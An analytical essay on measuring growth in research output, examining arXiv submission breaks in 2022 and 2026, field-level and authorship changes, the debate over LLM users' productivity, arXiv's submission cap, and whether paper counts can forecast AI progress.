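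Dividing AI papers by all papers in the same database cancels the effect of an expansion only if it increases both counts by the same proportion, and many expansions do not. If a database of a million papers, 5% of them on AI, adds 50,000 conference papers, 40% of them on AI, the AI share rises from 5% to 6.7%, an increase of a third. Relabelling papers as AI also raises the share as well as the count.

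Submission counts track research output more closely than acceptance counts, because they don't depend on how many papers a conference accepts. However, researchers usually resubmit rejected papers elsewhere, and the main machine learning conferences have deadlines spread over the year, so the same paper can be counted more than once in a year. If each submission has a 25% chance of acceptance and researchers give up after three attempts, the average paper is submitted 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² ≈ 2.31 times. If the acceptance rate fell to 20%, this would rise to 2.44, and total submissions would increase by about 5.5% even if the number of papers stayed the same.

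Counting distinct authors shifts attention from papers to people:

papers = (distinct authors × papers per author) / (authors per paper).

If the number of papers jumps while the number of authors keeps to its trend, authors are publishing more papers each or working in smaller teams. Splitting one study into several papers doesn't change the number of authors. But that number rises when teams credit more contributors, and databases can confuse people with the same name. New outlets also bring in new authors, so counting authors doesn't correct for changes in coverage.

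The best check on revisions and delays is to compare data vintages, which are downloads of the same series made at different dates. For example, if a database listed 9,000 papers for 2023 at the end of 2024 and lists 10,000 now, the earlier count was 90% complete. An analyst could then estimate the full 2025 count by dividing the number listed at the end of 2026 by 0.9. This assumes that the delay has not changed and that the extra papers were added late, not already in the database and relabelled. The method also requires someone to have kept the old files, and it can't detect a mistake that both vintages share.

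### When new venues are part of the growth

Every method of removing venue expansion assumes that it is independent of research output, but organisers often add venues because researchers write more. Suppose that, in the invented example from the start of this section, there were no workshops and the established outlets published every paper until year 3. That year researchers wrote 20% more papers than the trend implied, and the new conference opened to publish the excess because the established outlets had no room for it. The yearly counts would match those in the table, but a fixed panel would show steady growth of 10% and miss a real jump.

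Data from established outlets can help show whether a new outlet drew papers away from them or absorbed additional work. In the first case, the established outlets should have shrunk or grown more slowly. In the second, their submissions should have risen before the new outlet opened. ICML's expansion in 2026 fits the second case, as far as submissions measure research, because its acceptance rate hardly changed. Holding ICML at its 2025 size would therefore remove an increase that came from authors submitting more papers.

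In 2021 ACL began Findings, a new proceedings which took in papers that the main conference would have rejected, some of which would have appeared elsewhere. Findings was also a late response to two years of rapid growth. Submissions rose from 1,544 in 2018 to 3,429 in 2020, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics* (2020), and had stopped rising by the time Findings began. A count of papers that excludes Findings therefore misses part of that growth, and one that includes it places that part in 2021, after the growth had ended.

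## The arXiv record from 2022 to 2026

arXiv's monthly totals go back to 1991, and because they come from a single repository, new conferences and tracks cannot inflate them. In October 2026 Contaldi used these totals to examine whether AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, had changed how many papers researchers post. The analysis was also an experiment in using an agent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft, while Contaldi chose the questions, reviewed the results and took responsibility for them. The work took about 3.75 hours and 60 or so exchanges with the model. Contaldi estimates that it would otherwise have taken at least a working week.

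### The model and the search

The model is a segmented regression with extra terms for the calendar:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − kⱼ) + s(month) + w·ln[W(t)/21.75] + e(t).

The growth rate changes by cⱼ at each knot kⱼ. The term s(month) is an offset for each calendar month, measured relative to January, and it absorbs anything that recurs every year, such as university terms. W(t) is the number of weekdays in the month, and 21.75 is the average. The coefficient w measures how strongly submissions depend on the number of weekdays, and is 0.87 for the whole archive.

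Contaldi fitted the model to data from January 2010 onwards, because the mix of fields had been fairly stable since then, and kept two knots fixed at April 2020 and April 2021 for the pandemic. The search for further breaks went as follows:

1. Place one additional knot at each month in turn, refit the model and calculate BIC, the score that penalises extra parameters.
2. Repeat this for every pair of months.
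3. Keep the configuration with the lowest BIC, and report as the uncertainty every date whose BIC is within 2 points of it.

The search used no information about when companies released AI models. Contaldi compared the break dates with the release dates only afterwards.

### Breaks in 2022 and 2026

With one additional knot, the best estimate for the date of the break is the turn of 2022 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of October 2022 to February 2023. Growth was about 16% a year after the break, compared with 9% before it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of the uncertainty range, so the release would seem to explain the break if the analysis stopped there.

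Adding a second knot lowers BIC by another 41 points, or 25 after allowing for autocorrelation. One knot moves to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other falls between December 2025 and February 2026. The single knot had been a compromise between these two changes. The mid-2022 date coincides with the end of the slump that followed the pandemic surge, so nobody can tell from these totals whether growth changed then or merely recovered.

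The 2026 break is better supported. It falls in the same three months even if the record September is left out, although the improvement in BIC shrinks to 20 points (12 with the autocorrelation allowance). It also appears in year-on-year growth, which needs no trend model. Submissions from January to September 2026 were 30.0% higher than in the same months of 2025. The equivalent increase was 16.6% the year before, 18.2% in 2024 and 11.2% in 2023. Annual growth between 1997 and 2022 averaged 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.0 percentage points, so the 2024 and 2025 figures are high but not exceptional, while the 2026 figure is four standard deviations above the mean.

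### Which fields grew

To see where the growth came from, Contaldi counted papers by category from January 2022. Because authors can cross-list their papers, he removed from the other groups every paper also listed under computer science. For each group he fitted a trend up to November 2025 and measured the excess, the average distance above that trend from December 2025 to September 2026.

The table also gives each excess as years of growth at the earlier rate, calculated as ln(1 + excess) / ln(1 + yearly growth). For papers outside computer science, this is ln 1.171 / ln 1.081, or 2.0 years.

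| Group | Yearly growth to Nov 2025 | Excess | Years of earlier growth | Growth, Jan–Sep 2025 | Growth, Jan–Sep 2026 | Best break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 24.2% | 5.5% | 0.2 | 23.9% | 33.0% | Mar 2026 (weak) |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 46.6% | −4.9% | – | 40.5% | 42.7% | none |
| Computation and language (cs.CL) | 44.1% | −21.0% | – | 21.0% | 19.2% | Feb 2024 |
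| All outside computer science | 8.1% | 17.1% | 2.0 | 10.4% | 27.6% | Feb 2026 |
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 26.5% | 3.3 | 6.1% | 43.6% | Mar 2026 |
| Statistics | 10.0% | 26.1% | 2.4 | 15.1% | 38.3% | May 2025 |
| Quantum physics | 12.3% | 17.7% | 1.4 | 13.3% | 33.6% | Sep 2025 |
| Economics | 15.9% | 17.2% | 1.1 | 22.5% | 33.9% | Dec 2024 |
| Condensed matter | 5.7% | 12.3% | 2.1 | 9.2% | 17.1% | Nov 2025 |
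| Astrophysics | 7.5% | 8.8% | 1.2 | 12.1% | 14.3% | Sep 2024 |
| Quantitative biology | 13.9% | −12.0% | – | 19.7% | −3.4% | Sep 2025 (weak) |

Contaldi concludes that the two breaks have different origins. From 2022 to 2025, computer science grew three times as fast as the rest of arXiv, which kept growing at about its old pace. In 2026, growth sped up sharply in the rest of arXiv but not in cs.AI or cs.CL.

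The part about 2026 is well supported. Contaldi reports an excess of 16 standard errors outside computer science and 21 in mathematics. Those standard errors are about 1.5 times too small because they leave out the uncertainty of the extrapolated trend, but the corrected figures of 11 and 14 are still far too large to be noise. The same correction lowers the figure for computer science from 2.6 to 1.8, so its excess may be noise. But its growth rose from 24% to 33%, so the change probably affected computer science as a whole too. The large deficit in cs.CL means little, because that category had already slowed in 2024 and the fitted trend of 44% a year was out of date.

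The 8.1% growth outside computer science does not establish Contaldi's claim that chatbots left no detectable trace there. It matches the historical rate of arXiv as a whole, but that rate includes computer science. If computer science was already growing faster than the other fields before 2022, those fields grew more slowly than the total, and 8.1% could itself be an acceleration. The category counts begin in January 2022, so they cannot show whether growth sped up that year, either in computer science or elsewhere. Mixing fields with different growth rates would raise arXiv's total growth rate by at most half a percentage point a year, far too little to explain a rise from 9% to 16%.

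Mathematics supplied almost half of the additional papers outside computer science in the first nine months of 2026 (13,726 of 28,041). Its monthly count was about 15% above the previous year's until February, then 32% above in May, 46% in June and July, 79% in August and 108% in September. A single change in the growth rate would produce much the same pattern, because each month compares a longer stretch of fast growth with the year before, so the rising percentages don't establish that growth is still accelerating. If growth had switched in mid-March from 7% a year to a fourfold increase a year, the increases from May to September would have been 34%, 49%, 67%, 86% and 108%. No field can quadruple its output every year for long, so growth will have to slow, but six months of data cannot show when.

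### A sixfold rise in AI papers?

Press coverage reported much faster growth in the AI categories. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reported that computer science submissions had increased sixfold in two years, and the scientist Avasthi (2026) gave the same figure for cs.AI alone. In Contaldi's data, cs.AI grew 40.5% one year and 42.7% the next, which only doubles it in two years.

For computer science as a whole, the sixfold figure is wrong. Contaldi counted 19,618 papers with a computer science listing in September 2026, so a sixfold rise in two years would require about 3,300 in September 2024. The cs.AI category alone averaged nearly that many in 2024, about 2,750 a month. That average comes from Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), who downloaded the category's papers for *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* and found 12,520 in 2021, 14,805 in 2022, 21,847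 in 2023, 33,061 in 2024 and 44,832 in 2025. Growth from 2022 to 2025 averaged 45% a year, close to Contaldi's trend.

The same numbers rule out a sixfold rise in all papers listed under cs.AI, since September 2026 had 6,008, about twice the monthly average for 2024. The claim could still be true of primary listings, which exclude papers cross-listed from other categories such as machine learning. If the primary count rose from 600 to 3,600 while cross-lists barely grew, the total would only about double. Neither Gault nor Avasthi says which count the figure refers to, but it most likely refers to primary listings, and Gault probably applied a figure for cs.AI to all of computer science.

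Part of a sixfold rise in primary cs.AI listings would come from relabeling. Authors who once filed a paper under machine learning and cross-listed it to cs.AI may now do the reverse, which raises the primary count without adding a paper. That switch doesn't affect counts that include cross-lists, but those counts still rise when authors add cs.AI to papers they would once have listed only in other categories.

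### Who wrote the additional papers

arXiv attributes its overload partly to a few people who submit a great deal. Contaldi checked this for mathematics by downloading the author lists for September 2025 and September 2026.

| | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3,945 | 8,203 |
| Distinct authors | 8,267 | 13,536 |
| Papers per author | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| Authors per paper | 2.33 | 2.09 |
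| Authors on more than five papers | 3 | 53 |
| Papers with an author on three or more | 7.8% | 23.5% |

The identity from the previous section that links papers to authors splits the growth, on a log scale, into 67% from more distinct authors, 18% from higher output per author and 15% from smaller teams. Contaldi infers that the increase comes from more authors who each write one or two papers.

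The number of distinct authors could have risen without any growth in the population of mathematicians who post. Most of them post nothing in a given month, so if the same people write more often, more of them will appear in any one September. Suppose that a fixed group of authors posts at random, all at the same average rate. To match 1.11 papers per active author, that rate must be 0.21 papers a month, which means 19% of the group appears in any month. Between the two Septembers, the total number of author slots (papers times authors per paper) rose by 87%. If everyone in the group had increased their output by that much, the number of distinct authors in the month would have risen by 71%, more than the 64% that Contaldi observed. Counting distinct authors over a whole year would give a much better measure of how many are new.

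Prolific authors also matter somewhat more than Contaldi's account implies. The number of papers with at least one author listed on three or more papers that month rose from about 310 to 1,930, which accounts for 38% of the total increase. Part of this rise comes from different people who share a name, since a larger sample contains more of them. To remove such effects, Contaldi drew random samples of 3,945 papers from September 2026, and the share of papers with a prolific author fell from 23.5% to 10.8%. But discarding half the papers also halves each author's apparent output, so the procedure would hide a real doubling in output per author. The true share lies between these two figures. Either way, most of the increase came from papers whose authors each posted only once or twice that month.

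The clearest change is in single-author papers. In mathematics, their share stayed near 28.8% from January 2022 to November 2025, then reached 37.7% by September 2026. From January to September 2026, mathematics had 70% more solo papers and 33% more multi-author papers than in the same months of 2025. In condensed matter, where few people publish alone, solo papers rose 71% and multi-author papers 13%. A test on total output would have missed the shift in quantitative biology, where solo papers rose 44% and multi-author papers fell 9%, while the total fell 3.4% from the year before.

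### Did AI agents cause the 2026 break?

Contaldi thinks agents are the likely cause, because they let one person carry a project from question to finished paper. The timing fits for arXiv as a whole. Companies released a group of models designed for long autonomous work in the last quarter of 2025, and the break comes two to four months later. No comparable break follows earlier models, since adding a third knot anywhere between January 2023 and November 2025 makes BIC worse by at least 4 points.

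The timing in individual fields fits the model releases less well. The best-fitting single breaks in astrophysics, economics and statistics fall between September 2024 and May 2025, before the models in question. In mathematics, the share of solo papers began to rise between July and November 2025, about six months before the number of papers did. Tools that improved gradually, and that each field adopted at its own pace, would explain this spread of dates better than one group of releases. New models also appear every few months, so almost any break date will fall shortly after a release.

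Comparing fields provides a stronger test than matching dates, because a field unaffected by an event shows what would have happened to an affected field without it. The simplest version, which economists call difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Here the excess was 17.1% outside computer science and 5.5% inside it, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. Anything that raised submissions in every field by the same proportion, such as a change in how arXiv counts papers, would cancel out.

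But computer science is a poor comparison group, because its researchers have the same tools. If agents raised output there too, the 11.6-point difference understates their effect in other fields. If AI research was cooling after its boom, as the slowdown in cs.CL suggests, the difference overstates that effect. arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers, which applied only to computer science, also took effect just before the break. The rule can explain at most a few points of the gap, because survey papers were a small share of the total, unless position papers were far more common.

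Comparing fields by how much the tools should help them is more informative. Contaldi finds the largest excesses where research is mostly formal reasoning and writing, and smaller ones where it needs a laboratory or a telescope. The same pattern appears within mathematics. Between the two Septembers, papers increased 2.9-fold in differential geometry and about 2.5-fold in number theory, but only 1.6-fold in numerical analysis and in optimisation. A rise in submissions by a few careless authors would be unlikely to follow this order. However, Contaldi had no independent measure of how formal a field is and described the order after seeing the results. A proper test would use ratings from researchers who had not seen the counts.

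Particle physics is a cleaner comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences, funding and publishing habits. Theory papers grew 4.3% in 2025 and 21.6% in 2026, with a break in December 2025. Experimental papers grew 13.8% and then 10.6%, with no break in either year. The agent explanation predicts this difference. But experimental papers are also 14.6% above their earlier trend, almost the same as theory papers (14.5%). The experimental excess is poorly measured, because the earlier trend was almost flat, at 1.7% a year, and was based on only about 200 papers a month.

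Authorship in experimental particle physics is not a perfect control either. Contaldi notes that the field's solo papers grew 13% over two years, while its multi-author papers grew 30%. In 2026 alone, though, solo papers rose 28% and multi-author papers 6%. This may be a rebound, since solo papers had fallen 11% the year before, but the one-year figures resemble those of the fields that are supposed to have changed.

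Data on who uses the tools seem to contradict the explanation. Yang (2026), in *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, found that about 2.1% of scientists whose GitHub profiles link to their researcher identifier used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in February 2026. Economists and social scientists used it most, at up to 3.4%, and mathematicians were among those who used it least. Contaldi suggests that what matters is how well a tool performs a field's central task, not how many people adopt it.

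A simpler answer is that these data do not capture all AI use. A mathematician who works out a proof in a chat window leaves no record on GitHub. If only 2.1% of authors had used agents, they would have needed to write about nine times their usual output to account for the excess outside computer science. Either many more people used AI in ways that Yang's method could not detect, or AI was not the main cause. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence for or against the AI explanation.

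Other explanations have larger problems. The growth of AI research cannot explain a rise that remains after every paper with a computer science listing is removed. Changes in arXiv's rules should have lowered the count, because they made posting harder. Gault reports that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough, and that in May arXiv announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. A few mass submitters could not have produced an increase spread over so many subfields and authors. Contaldi concedes that an unrelated change confined to formal fields would produce the same pattern, but knows of no such change.

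arXiv's staff also see the proposed mechanism directly. They describe a marked increase in AI-written papers, in narrow papers with little content, and in single studies that authors have split into several articles. Together with the size of the rise and its pattern across fields, this makes AI tools the most plausible cause of most of the increase in mathematics. It also means that a doubling of papers need not be anything like a doubling of results.

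### The dispute over individual authors

Another way to look for an effect is to follow individual researchers before and after they start using AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), using 2.1 million preprints posted to three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To build a detector of AI-assisted text, they had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite older abstracts and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which the detector flagged one of that author's abstracts.

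Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% on the social science server SSRN, relative to similar authors who never adopted. The increases ranged from 23.7% to 89.3% depending on the server and the author's background. They were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which is consistent with the models saving the most effort for people writing in a second language. The researchers did not present these figures as proof that adoption caused the increases.

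Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, objected to the way the study dates adoption. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, an author who posts n papers in a month has a probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

of at least one flag. Authors are therefore most likely to "adopt" in a busy month. The month before, which serves as the baseline, cannot contain a flagged paper, or adoption would have come earlier. That makes it an unusually quiet month.

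For example, if an author posts one paper a month on average, with random variation, and a detector flags 15% of papers at random, the author's expected output in a month with no flags is 0.85 papers. After "adoption" it returns to 1, an apparent increase of 18%, although the author's underlying rate has not changed.

In simulations with 100,000 authors and no real effect, the method found a significant increase 99.8% of the time. When Renault and colleagues assigned adoption dates at random instead, it did so 4.9% of the time. They then repeated the original analysis on arXiv data with several kinds of placebo:

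| How a paper gets flagged | Average effect (log scale) |
|---|---|
| AI detector, as in the original study | 0.36 |
| Abstract contains "data", "paper" or "find" | 0.37 |
| At random | 0.30 |
| AI detector, applied before ChatGPT existed | 0.11 |

The close match between the first two rows is not enough to refute the original result, because the size of the false effect depends on how often papers are flagged. With random flags, the effect was 0.16 when 10% of papers were flagged and 0.44 when 30% were. A placebo is therefore a fair comparison only if it flags papers as often as the detector does.

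Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that adjustment in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*. Their detector flagged 14.7% of papers. Compared with a baseline in which the same share of papers was flagged at random, adopters' output was still about 13% higher (0.119 on the log scale, with a 95% interval from 7% to 18%). They also tried four designs in which the dating rule cannot create an effect. In one, they identified adopters from their 2023 papers and found a 17.3% rise in their output between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. In another, they added later adopters to the comparison group so that both groups had the same quiet baseline month. This gave an estimate of about 7%, which they regard as a lower bound. The same tests found no significant effect in data from before ChatGPT.

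The reply supports a positive association but not the original size, and Kusumegi and colleagues now defend only the association's existence and direction. The 17.3% estimate is the less convincing of the two because it has no comparison group, and arXiv outside computer science grew by about 17% over the same two years. Some of that growth came from new authors, so the two figures are not equivalent, but a general rise in output could account for part of the estimate. None of the designs solves the more basic problem that people may start using AI because they have many papers to write.

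An effect of this size is compatible with Contaldi finding none in the totals. If a fifth of authors outside computer science had adopted chatbots by mid-2024 and each wrote 7–17% more, the total would have been 1–3% higher, less than a typical month's deviation from trend. Contaldi's method avoids the dating error because it uses the same calendar dates for everyone, regardless of what each author posted. However, it measures how a whole field responded, so it cannot isolate the effect on the people who used the tools.

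### The limit on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three under consideration at any time. Boboris (2026) announced the rule in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The announcement reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two, which is equivalent to annual growth of about 10% and then 40%. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

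Rejected papers count towards the limit, but each paper counts only against the person who submits it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns submitting. Even without such workarounds, the limit could directly affect only papers with an author who had three or more papers that month. In mathematics, those made up at most 23.5% of the September total.

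Gault reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the rule by saying that a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This is compatible with Contaldi's finding that the increase in mathematics is widely spread. Contaldi's author lists cover papers that arXiv accepted, but moderators also read the ones they reject, so a few people could cause much of the work while contributing little to the published count.

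The total kept rising. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported 42,152 submissions in October, a record. That was 4% more than in September, which had the same number of weekdays, and 52% more than in October 2025. The limit did not reverse the growth, but October might have been higher without it. Measuring the limit's effect requires an estimate of how many papers each field would have posted under the old rules, and Contaldi planned to add that comparison to a revision of the paper. Mathematics will be the hardest field to estimate, because its growth had changed only half a year before the limit began.

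## From a break in paper counts to a forecast of AI progress

People care about breaks in paper counts mainly because they expect them to show how fast AI will advance. The inference has four premises:

1. The count of papers has a break.
2. The break reflects more research, and not only more papers.
3. More research speeds up AI progress.
4. The new growth rate will last.

Each premise can fail even if the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming those before it are true, should give all four together only a 41% chance (0.8⁴). AI progress may still speed up if the argument fails, but the paper count would not be the reason to expect it.

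Writers rarely argue explicitly from a break in paper counts to a forecast of AI progress, but charts can suggest the argument. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) charts the doubling times of AI performance, research and investment together, then extends a trend in capabilities to 2030. Its forecast uses capability data. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years are almost perfectly correlated on a log scale, so the chart can't show that research drives performance, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion from it.

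Whether the first premise holds depends on which series is used. arXiv's 2026 break is well supported, but it is mostly outside computer science, in fields that do little to improve AI. If AI agents caused the break, the extra papers are a result of earlier AI progress, so they are poor evidence of a new cause.

### More papers or more research

A count of papers measures the growth of research only if the average amount of research in each paper stays constant. AI tools can change that amount quickly by making papers less work to write.

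In one extreme case, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026, written by a model it had not released. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they cover 372 problems, so counting problems instead of manuscripts roughly halves the apparent output. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, which means it published work on about 9% of them.

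The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code. About 400 had none, and OpenAI warned that such results may contain errors. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. That is 0.4% of the release, but it is a lower limit on the share with errors because it counts only errors found within a day.

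The release added a large amount of real mathematics, so it partly supports the second premise. It also shows that papers are now only loosely tied to effort. A paper used to be a sign that someone had thought a question worth weeks or months of work, but *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) gives the company's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use.

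OpenAI posted the release on the code-hosting site GitHub, so the release itself did not add to arXiv's count. If the company had posted everything in arXiv's mathematics section in September 2026, that section's count would have been 9% higher and the archive's total 1.8% higher. Both counts would have returned to trend the next month. In annual data, though, a spike in the last year can look like the start of faster growth.

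Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. On a log scale, releases rose about a quarter as much as activity. If the same ratio held between papers and finished research, a doubling of papers would correspond to about 19% more finished research. The comparison is rough because a paper is a finished product, more like a software release than a line of code.

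Measures of content can also grow more slowly than the number of papers. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) uses new phrases in paper titles to measure how much ground research covers, and finds roughly linear growth. This is weak evidence that knowledge grows linearly, because an important result may need no new phrase, and a new phrase may be only a fashionable label. Chen and colleagues, who built the KnowMe tool for finding promising papers on arXiv, cite evaluations that found missing analyses and poorly supported conclusions in the output of automated research systems. A better test of the second premise would have experts rate random samples of papers from before and after the break.

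### How research turns into progress

Even if research has grown faster, its effect on progress depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In a model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the growth rate of a technology is

g = θ · R^λ / A^β.

Here A is the level of the technology, R is the amount of research and θ sets the scale. A λ below 1 means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. A positive β means improvements get harder as the technology advances. If R grows at a constant rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

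If λ = β = 1, progress eventually grows as fast as research. If research growth jumped from 10% to 23% a year, as in the OECD's figures, the technology's growth rate would take about five and a half years to get halfway to its new value. A level shift of 22% in research would make progress 22% faster at first, but the effect would fade. In this model, a sudden break in research speeds up progress either gradually or temporarily.

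Published research is also only one source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published model designs and public training data from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared the resulting small models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computing needed to reach a given score 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, the designs account for about a third of the combined gain.

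The designs may matter more in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Better data can also come from research, so a third is not the share of progress that comes from papers. Still, the experiment shows that a count of papers leaves out much of what improves a model.

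### Pretraining loss and paper counts

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. This stage is called pretraining, and its loss measures how poor the predictions are, so a lower loss is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

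In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a segmented regression to this record, leaving out an internal model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss, measured on OpenAI's own code, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The probability that a model typically gave to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the break and 17% a year after it.

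Paper counts did not show this change. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers per year in arXiv's artificial intelligence category tripled, while OpenAI's loss hardly improved. In 2026 the loss fell much faster, but the category grew only slightly faster than it had the year before. Someone who predicted the loss from paper counts would have expected rapid progress between 2022 and 2025 and no acceleration in 2026.

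The break in the loss also has weaknesses, since it comes from about a dozen points and a knot chosen by searching, with only about nine months of data after it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on little data.

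The series also depends on which models OpenAI chose to train. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released in February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out after the break. A curve of the best loss to date would place part of the improvement a year earlier.

Even if the break is real, the pace of research may not have changed in February 2026. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's president described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining, solved the problem, and then applied the accumulated improvements with much more computing power. Steady research would then have produced an abrupt break in the loss. This explanation fits the dates well, though AI tools may also have sped up the work.

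### Other measures of progress

Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

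Test scores began rising faster one or two years after the number of computer science papers did. Epoch AI combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024. METR's measure of task length began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The delay could be the time research takes to improve products. But reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning arrived at about the same time as the faster scores, and one pair of breaks is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

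Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the measure. Epoch AI compared four measures and found no acceleration in one, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted those results best. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a thread begun in 2024 (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*), traced the 2024 break in the ECI to OpenAI's models alone. Anthropic's models showed a similar break in late 2025. An industry-wide curve that follows the best model can therefore bend when one company changes its methods, even if the others do not.

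The ECI and METR's own index, MCI, show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the mismatch, METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length.

AI can also improve faster on tests than at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths predicted from test scores with those in companies' internal research. At an 80% success rate, the predicted lengths were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Forecasters therefore have to specify which kind of progress they mean, because a break in one measure may not appear in another.

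### Work inside companies

Many researchers who build the leading models work at companies that do not have to publish their methods. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated to release even its loss figures, because they help competitors judge its position. The same concern gives companies a reason to keep their best methods secret. If they publish a smaller share of their work as it becomes more valuable, paper counts will understate the growth in research output.

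Current proposals for tracking the automation of AI research rely on data other than paper counts. Pachocki wants developers to compare pretraining loss and agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks, and Lorica notes that limiting it would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Davidson asks companies to publish data on algorithmic progress.

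None of these measures is a publication count. A count does not show whether a person or an AI system did the work, or whether the result improved any model. It could serve only as background to these measures, alongside records of who did which part of the research.

### Forecasting after a suspected break

The fourth premise concerns the future. Even if a break is real, a forecaster has to choose which years to fit a trend to. Including years from before the break biases the forecast towards the old growth rate. Using only recent years avoids that bias but leaves few data points, so noise affects the forecast more.

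The table shows the typical error, on a log scale, of a forecast three years ahead. It assumes nine years of data, independent noise of about 10% a year, and a possible slope change three years before the data end.

| True growth before and after | All nine years | Last four years | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 9%, then 16% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
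| 10%, then 23% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

If growth has not changed, discarding the older data makes the forecast much worse. Using all the data and using only the recent data are about equally accurate when growth rises from 9% to 16%, and only a larger change clearly favours the recent data. Averaging the two forecasts is a good compromise because it performs fairly well in all three cases. A segmented regression with the correct knot has an error of about 0.22 in each case, but the forecaster would need to know the date of the break.

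Waiting for a significant result before adopting the new growth rate introduces another error, a tendency to predict too much growth. In the five-conference series, a slope change at 2022 has to reach about 0.145 to be significant. An acceleration as large as the OECD's, 0.112, would typically pass the test only if noise had exaggerated it by 30% or more.

This problem is worst near the end of a series, where a break is hardest to confirm and forecasters most want to use it. Small errors in the growth rate also compound. O'Neill and colleagues extrapolate a doubling time of seven months, which implies about 1,250-fold growth in six years. A doubling time of eight months would imply 512-fold growth.

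### How two forecasts of paper counts fared

In Chen and colleagues' segmented growth model, computer science submissions to arXiv grew 9.5% a year in 2020–2022 and 25.2% a year in 2023–2025. The first period runs from the pandemic surge to the slump that followed, so 9.5% may be too low a baseline. Extending that rate from 2022 would have underestimated 2025 submissions by a third.

The new rate did not last either. Submissions from January to October 2026 were 36.5% higher than in the same months of 2025, so a forecast based on 25.2% growth would have been 8% too low within a year. That error is small, but the right growth rate for the next decade is much less certain.

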